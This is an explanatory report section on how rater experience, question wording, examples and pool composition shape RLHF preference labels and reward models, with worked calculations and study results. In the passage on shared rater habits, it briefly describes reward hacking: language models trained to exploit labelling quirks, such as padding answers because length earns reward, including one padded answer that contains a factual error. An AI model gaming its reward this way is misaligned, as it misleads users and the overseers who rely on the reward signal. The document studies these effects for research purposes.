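In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different ways of giving preferences. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle's path. The researchers tried to influence them to judge clips either by the points the vehicle gained during the clip or by regret, which measures how far its moves fell short of the best possible play.

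Suppose the vehicle loses a point for each move, and gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. It starts ten moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 40. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects the only two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal.

| | Collects the coins | Heads for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −1 | −3 |
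| Most points it can still gain | 37 | 43 |
| Shortfall from the best total of 40 | 4 | 0 |

A person who counts points during the clip prefers the first clip, while a person who judges by regret prefers the second, even though both could want the vehicle to score as highly as possible.

Showing participants either quantity next to each clip moved their choices towards it, although the researchers never told them to use it. Each group had about 40 people. Teaching people to calculate the quantity had the same effect, with ten people per group. Other participants learned a method in this game and then judged clips from a different game. The training carried over for counting points but not for regret, and the researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret had tired the participants.

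Another experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers hoped to encourage a third way of judging by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but the question significantly shifted people towards regret. Even careful researchers can therefore misjudge the effect of their wording.

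Labels that followed the instructions more closely weren't always more useful. People trained to count points did so more consistently, but an algorithm learned a scoring rule from their labels that led to worse play than the rule it learned from untrained people's labels.

These results come from small groups playing games whose scoring rules they had just learned, and raters of chatbot answers seldom have such rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also expect their methods to matter most for tasks with many steps, because the ways of judging they studied mostly coincide for a single response. Even so, the experiments show that changing only the question can change people's labels. If a developer asks programmers which function reflects better engineering and asks crowdworkers which one they prefer, any gap between the two groups' labels may come from the question.

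### Examples that pass on their authors' habits

Worked examples can influence raters in unintended ways. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 older language benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test material. For each, they identified the most common wording pattern among the examples in the instructions. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of those examples and in 60.5% of what the workers wrote.

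Some of this similarity could come from the tasks, since a question about duration naturally begins with "how long". The researchers therefore collected questions from ten participants, with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the duration questions began with "how long", compared with 38% without. In a task about identifying who or what a text refers to, 32% of questions used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without.

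This was a small test, and people writing questions have more opportunity to copy a pattern than people choosing between two outputs. But examples could also mislead raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that an early OpenAI project gave its raters about 100 example comparisons made by the researchers. If the better function in most of the examples happened to have more comments, raters might learn to reward comments. Novices would probably be more vulnerable because they have fewer other ideas about what makes code good. Parmar and colleagues recommend building a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random selection.

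### Can instructions replace experience?

Instructions can specify what a novice should value, but they may not help her see when an output falls short. A rule that correctness comes first may change her label if she prefers the tidy, faulty median function because she thinks the user mainly wants an explanation, but it makes no difference if she believes the function is correct. In that case, the developer would have to tell her to test it on a list of even length.

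A checklist of such tests passes on some of its author's experience, but it covers only the faults the author foresaw. It may also be incomplete because experts can't always put their standards into words, as the study of business proposals suggested.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the effects of guidelines and tools for checking. The same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model.

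| What the raters had | Improvement in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Guidelines and notes on each item as well | 1.1 points |
| Search engines and advanced language models as well | 3.2 points |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The extra 0.7 points with guidelines could therefore mostly reflect a difference between the sets, but the further 2.1 points with tools are harder to explain that way. Being able to check seems to have helped more than knowing the criteria. It is less clear whether raters used the tools to look up facts or simply adopted a language model's opinion. The experiment also didn't compare raters with different amounts of experience.

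Yasunaga and colleagues provide a better example of what a simple check can miss. For questions in mathematics and college subjects, they selected responses that reached the correct answer, then asked experts to check the reasoning. They discarded about 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. A novice who had the answer key and understood that faulty reasoning counted as an error could still have passed many of the discarded responses.

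A developer could test why programmers and novices label code differently by randomly assigning raters from both groups to receive only a question, a question with ranked criteria, or a question with ranked criteria and a way to run the code. If the difference disappeared with the criteria alone, the two groups had probably been applying different standards. If it disappeared only when raters could also run the code, the novices had probably been unable to find the faults.

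Even with the same criteria, programmers might take "helpful" to mean "correct" while novices take it to mean "easy to follow". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend studying how raters interpret the criteria, or using statistical tests to detect questions that work differently in different groups. They argue that if groups understand a question differently, the developer should fix the question before treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

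### Three roles for raters

The purpose of the labels determines how a developer should treat any remaining disagreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply a single belief stated in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, in which they report their own beliefs. Coyne describes three roles that raters can have.

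In the first role, *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. Ouyang's team took this approach with InstructGPT and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. In the second role, *evidence*, raters help the designers learn a fact or find out what a community thinks. In the third, *authority*, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the population it will affect. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. For this role, the raters have to be a random or representative group, and the developer has to agree to give them this power.

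| Role | Standard for a label | Meaning of a difference between experienced and inexperienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Anyone who departs from the designers is wrong, however experienced |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | At least one group is wrong, and relevant experience makes error less likely |
| Evidence about a community | The range of views in that community | Neither group is wrong about its own views, but the mix of raters must reflect the community |
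| Authority | The raters' own reasonable decision | Neither group is wrong, and experience gives nobody an extra vote |

The raters' role also determines which checks make sense. Removing raters who often disagree with the researchers is sensible when raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose when the raters are the authority. Agreement between raters is a useful sign when there is one standard to find. When raters represent a divided public, high agreement may mean that the developer recruited too narrow a group.

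Coyne argues that designers who want to reward true answers should choose raters who are good at recognising the truth, not raters who think like the designers. A programmer who contradicts the researchers about the median function would then be doing what the researchers wanted.

Developers can signal the rater's role through the wording of the question. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for extension and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" for authority. For evidence, a developer can ask whether an output is true given what the rater knows, or whether most people would find it offensive.

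Ouyang's team asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instruction doesn't specify whose idea of helpfulness to use. A programmer might choose the function she knows to be correct, while a novice might choose the answer she would like to receive. Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little. This is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it and calls for research on how instructions affect the way raters approach the task.

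### A proof, a short story and medical advice

A proof's validity doesn't depend on the raters' authority or on how many of them accept it, so labels from raters who check validity are evidence about a fact. If a mathematician and a novice disagree about which of two proofs is valid, and only one is, one rater has made an error. It will usually be the novice, but a developer should test this with proofs of known validity.

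If both proofs are valid and the developer wants to know which one beginners find easier to follow, beginners' labels are the better evidence. A mathematician who prefers the shorter proof is right about her own preference, but she isn't one of the beginners the developer wants to learn about.

No such fact settles which of two short stories is better. If a publisher wants a model to write what its editors would accept, a label is wrong whenever the editors would have chosen the other story. This applies both to general readers who choose the smoother text and to trained writers whose taste differs from the editors'. If the developer wants to know what most users enjoy, the writers' labels accurately report the taste of only a small part of the audience. When writers and general readers disagree about prompted AI fiction, neither group's labels can be called wrong until someone has chosen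 a standard.

Coyne favours extension for questions of style because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products address people and outsiders have little standing to object. His argument seems weaker when a user has requested a story in a particular style, since her wishes matter more than the company's taste.

Medical advice raises several kinds of question. Whether diabetes can cause tiredness is a factual question, so a layperson who contradicts clinicians about it is probably wrong. Coyne recommends treating the accuracy of a medication dose the same way. People who have been ill may be better at predicting whether a warning will frighten patients than doctors who give such warnings every week. Coyne also draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation can notice harms that outsiders miss. By that argument, having been ill is relevant experience,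 even without medical training.

Whether a chatbot should name possible diseases or only recommend seeing a doctor depends partly on the likely benefits and harms. Doctors and patients could agree on these and still want different policies, without either being mistaken. The developer could choose the policy and take responsibility for the result, or let a representative group choose.

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, with raters and instructions suited to it. For the tired user, clinicians could judge accuracy and patients could judge how frightening the response is. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to combine the labels when the more accurate output was also the more frightening one. Coyne leaves the weighting open but points out that his three roles also apply to it. Clinicians can say how likely a brain tumour is, and patients can say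 how it feels to read about one, but neither experience establishes which should count for more.

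## What differences between raters do to the reward model

A developer who pools clinicians' and patients' labels without choosing weights in effect weights each group by the number of labels it supplied. How this affects the reward model depends on how the groups differ. Random mistakes shrink the gaps in score between outputs, though extra labels can make up for much of this effect. A standard or habit that a whole group shares becomes part of the score.

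### Random mistakes

Take two outputs whose scores should differ by 2, so that raters who make no slips pick the better one with probability p = σ(2), or 88%. Now suppose that slips flip a share e of all labels, regardless of the item. A label favours the better output if the rater preferred it and didn't slip, or preferred the other one and did:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

With e = 0.2, q is 0.73. Training converges to the gap that reproduces this share, which is log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps.

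| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flipped | Learned gap, 20% flipped | Learned gap, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Rearranging the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so slips shrink the gap, but the better output stays ahead as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Large gaps shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, the learned gap cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39, because even an output that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the labels. The reward model still scores an excellent answer above a poor one, but gives it little extra reward for being excellent.

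Slips also increase the number of labels needed to find the preferred output with the same confidence. When opinion on an item is nearly even, the number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when e is 0.2. A developer who knows e can undo the shrinkage by fitting q, rather than p, to the labels.

All this assumes that mistakes are equally common on every item, but a novice may make most of hers on the things she can't judge. Suppose correctness is worth 2 points and a tidy layout 1 point. Novices judge layout without error but guess about correctness 80% of the time, which flips 40% of those labels. The learned value of correctness falls to 0.31, while the value of layout stays at 1. Although each guess is random, the guesses consistently lower the weight on correctness, so a reward model that adds the two values will score a tidy wrong answer above an untidy right one.

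*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a related kind of noise in a simulation. The researchers made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons nearly random, with each option having a 40% to 60% chance of being chosen, and tested the trained models on clean data. The learned scores led to worse choices as the share of nearly random comparisons increased.

### Habits that raters share

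Some raters may favour longer outputs whatever the extra words contain. If each additional 100 words is worth λ points to them, they choose A with probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality gap + λ × length gap in hundreds of words).

A reward model trained on their labels learns the whole expression inside the brackets, because the labels don't separate the two terms. Suppose the terse, correct median function leads by 0.8 on quality, the faulty one comes with 200 more words of explanation, and λ is 0.5. The overall gap is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the raters pick the correct function 45% of the time. Collecting more labels from these raters makes the wrong result more likely. The correct function would win a majority by chance about 16% of the time with 101 labels, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001.

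Testing the reward model on new labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the problem. The problem gets worse when a language model is trained to maximize the scores, because each extra 100 words adds half a point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that this kind of training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows how much the preference for long responses can vary between reward models trained on labels from different pools of raters. The researchers trained one model on English-language labels from raters at Scale AI and another on labels in 13 other languages from raters at another company, Translated. They tested both on pairs from RM-Bench, which includes each response in a short version, a long version and a long version with added formatting. The table shows how often each model scored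 the better response higher when that response was short.

| Version of the worse response | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The models performed equally well when length gave no advantage, but adding words to the worse response lowered the English model's score by nearly 25 points and the multilingual model's by about six. The two pools of raters labelled different prompts under different instructions. The English pool also combined general raters with people who had science degrees or had worked as software engineers, so the gap can't be attributed to any one kind of experience.

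An example from the same paper shows what this taste could lead to. A user asks for a folk melody in ABC notation, which writes music as plain text. The original language model gives a tune and a short explanation. After training against the English reward model, it writes a guide to the notation, then the tune, then a line-by-line commentary. The guide wrongly describes an apostrophe as raising a note by a semitone, when it raises it by an octave. A musician who uses ABC would probably notice the error, while another rater might see only a more thorough answer. But a single example can't show that the reward for length caused the change.

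### Mixing two pools

When two groups prefer opposite outputs, the make-up of the pool decides which one the reward model favours. The comparison of writers and general readers by Chakrabarty and Dhillon gives convenient numbers. When the AI had only been prompted, the writers' majority vote went to the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and the general readers' in 44.0%. If writers supply a share w of the labels, the human text wins:

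0.827w + 0.440(1 − w).

This is more than half when w is above 0.060/0.387, or about 16%.

| Labels from writers | Labels favouring the human text | Learned gap in favour of the human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 10% | 48% | −0.09 |
| 16% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 83% | 1.56 |

A developer who hires one writer for every nine general readers would get a reward model that scores the chatbot's prose slightly higher. Hiring two writers for every eight general readers would reverse that ranking, even though nobody's taste has changed. An even split would produce a gap of 0.55, which matches neither group's preferences.

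The 16% threshold is only an illustration rather than an estimate. Each vote combined three writers or five general readers, and majority votes are usually more lopsided than individual labels. Using individual choices from the larger study of the same writers would give a threshold of about 24%. The general readers' 44.0% also comes from only 150 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about eight points, which alone would allow any threshold from zero to about 30%. And a real reward model learns from features of the text, not from whether a person wrote it. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its excerpts, so no mixture of their labels would have favoured the human ones.

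Raters who state stronger preferences can also have more influence on the reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This raised the reward model's score on a standard test from 91.5 to 92.7. But if writers always said "much better" and general readers always said "slightly better", each writer's label would count three times as much as a reader's, and writers would need to supply only about 6% of the labels to decide which response the reward model prefers.

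In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which used the same loss, raters at Scale AI gave mostly firm preferences, while those at Translated hedged more often. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. The reward model trained on both pools scored lower on both of the paper's main tests than either the English or the multilingual model, although it was trained on more labels.

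### Reward models trained on different labels

Wang and colleagues recount results from 2024 in which a small Llama 2 model, trained on either of two older public datasets, scored below 55% at telling a good answer from a great one (guessing would give 50%). Larger Llama 3 models trained on three older datasets scored below 60%, while one trained on the more carefully labelled HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Noisy labels are a likely cause of the low scores, but the datasets also contained different prompts and outputs.

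*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve its reward model. No human rater had originally labelled those pairs. Random mistakes alone shouldn't make so many labels useless, so either the labels shared some errors or the pairs added little new information. In a smaller test, filtering the added pairs with AI judges improved the model's score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human raters left it 2.3 points above its starting level. Most of the benefit from human labelling appeared when the raters could use search engines and other tools.

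Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether developers should train only on items that raters agree about. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement and a random sample. The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement set was the least accurate. They also measured how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

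| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

No training set was best for every quality. The high-agreement items seem to have taught the model to detect factual mistakes, while the set with a range of agreement levels taught it more about coherence and which points a summary should include. Keeping only high-agreement items may therefore remove the comparisons that teach subtler qualities. But the study doesn't show whether the disagreements came from close calls, careless raters or groups with different standards. The random sample also closely resembled the set with a range of agreement levels.

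Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend almost the opposite. They train a first reward model, drop the pairs to which it gives similar scores, and train again on the rest. They point out that most items receive a single label, which is little evidence of how a population would split. Measuring the split directly would be too expensive, since an estimate within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels per item if opinion is even and 35 if it is 90 to 10. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample 12 times, it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

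The researchers report that the filtering improved the language models they trained, as judged by GPT-4. But a small gap can also mean that two groups of raters disagree. If writers supplied 16% of the labels in the mixture above, the first reward model would score human and AI prose almost the same. The filter would then discard the pairs on which writers and readers disagree most.

Filters that compare raters with one another have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels on each item, then dropped items where even those were far apart, and then dropped items with no clear winner. This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of the rise comes from selecting labels that agree. If five people toss coins to choose between two outputs, at least three of them must agree, so keeping three matching labels gives a kappa of 1 even though the labels are random. The effect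 is weaker on the six-point scale that Wang's team used, but it still raises kappa. As noted earlier, the same rule can also remove a programmer's objection, even if a second programmer among the five raters shares it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* comes closest to testing labels from people who do the task themselves, because raters who had worked in software engineering labelled its code items. The table compares reward models, each trained on one group's labels.

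| Labels used for training | Code pairs in RM-Bench | Coding pairs in JudgeBench | All subjects, when style favours the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 63.1% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| Raters with science and technology degrees | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Software engineers | 65.5% | 54.8% | 52.2% |

The model trained on the engineers' labels was not the best judge of code. On JudgeBench, a second test of whether a model can pick the correct response, it was just two pairs behind the general raters' model, in a set that the percentages suggest had only 42 coding pairs. More strikingly, the last column shows that the engineers' model did little better than chance when the worse response was longer or had more formatting.

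The most likely explanation is that the engineers received extra instructions about comments and coding style, while the tests count only correctness. The engineers mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their written reasons, compared with 31.3% for general raters. Even if the engineers were excellent at spotting bugs, their labels may have taught the model to reward well-commented code. The groups also labelled different items, and different numbers of them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the raters' experience.

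No published study appears to have trained one reward model on expert labels and another on crowd labels for the same items. Researchers could do this with MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled every item. They could then test both models on new items labelled by both groups. They would also need to train two models on labels from different experts, because models can differ even when their raters come from the same group. If each model predicted its own group's labels better than the other group's, and by more than the two expert models differed, the scores would reflect the groups' different standards.

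### Weighting raters by reliability

One remedy is to give more weight to raters who seem more reliable. If raters make independent errors and a rater is right with probability a, the best weight for her vote is log(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate rater can therefore outvote at most five raters who are right 60% of the time.

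It is hard to estimate *a* when most items have no known answer. Many methods infer it from how well raters agree with one another. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which combines a crowd's labels in this way before training a reward model, explicitly assumes that most users share an understanding of the desired behaviour. This assumption is reasonable if the raters who disagree with the majority are careless.

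Weighting raters by how often they agree with the majority fails in the earlier group of three programmers and seven general raters. Suppose the programmers label 100 pairs of functions correctly, while the general raters agree with them on 70 and all choose the tidy, faulty function on the other 30. The method will rate the general raters as always right and the programmers as right 70% of the time. If it caps its estimates at 99%, each general rater gets more than five times the weight of a programmer. Estimating accuracy from items with known answers would give the programmers more weight instead, provided those items included the kind of faults that mislead the general raters.

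To weight raters by reliability, the developer must store an identifier for each rater, because reliability is measured across one person's labels on many items. A random code is enough. Without it, the developer can see that some items had three dissenting votes, but not whether the same three people dissented each time.

### Modelling each pool separately

A developer who expects groups to have different standards can train the reward model to give a separate score for each group. The scores can share most of the model, with a small final part for writers and another for general readers. In the earlier mixture, the writers' score would favour the human text by 1.56 and the readers' score would favour the AI text by 0.24, and neither would depend on how many raters from each group the company hired. The developer would still have to choose which score to use, and could choose differently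 for a literary magazine than for a general chatbot.

This approach assumes that people within a pool judge alike and that each pool is large enough to train on. The first assumption is plausible for the writers, whose agreement was high, but much less plausible for general readers, whose kappa was close to zero on the same task. The developer needs to know at least which pool each label came from, and needs to know which rater gave it to check whether the pool shares one standard.

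*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models mixed standards with a reward model for robots that has four parts, each scoring a movement differently, and a router that weights them. It had the highest average results in all three groups of tasks tested, though not on every task. The weights depend only on the movement, not on who is judging it, so each movement still gets one score. The model can learn that smoothness matters more in some movements and speed in others. But if seven raters prefer one movement and three prefer another, it has to average their preferences, as any single reward model does.

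### Sending hard items to experts

Routing sends difficult items to experts and leaves the rest to cheaper raters. The developer needs to know who is qualified only when assigning the work, so raters' identities don't have to be stored. Gooding and Mansoor suggest a version in which software labels the pairs that have an obvious winner and people concentrate on the subtle ones.

The developer has to recognise hard items in advance and accept the experts' standard on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows one way to find such items. The researchers checked their reward model against carefully verified human labels and searched for new pairs that resembled its mistakes. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each label the model got wrong, and fewer for a label it got right with more confidence. They sent the new pairs to AI judges, along with similar human-labelled examples, but a developer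 could send them to programmers instead.

Disagreement among crowdworkers is a less dependable way to choose which items to send to programmers. If all the crowdworkers prefer the tidy median function, the item looks easy and is never sent to a programmer. A developer can estimate how often this happens by also sending programmers a random sample of the items on which all the crowdworkers agreed.
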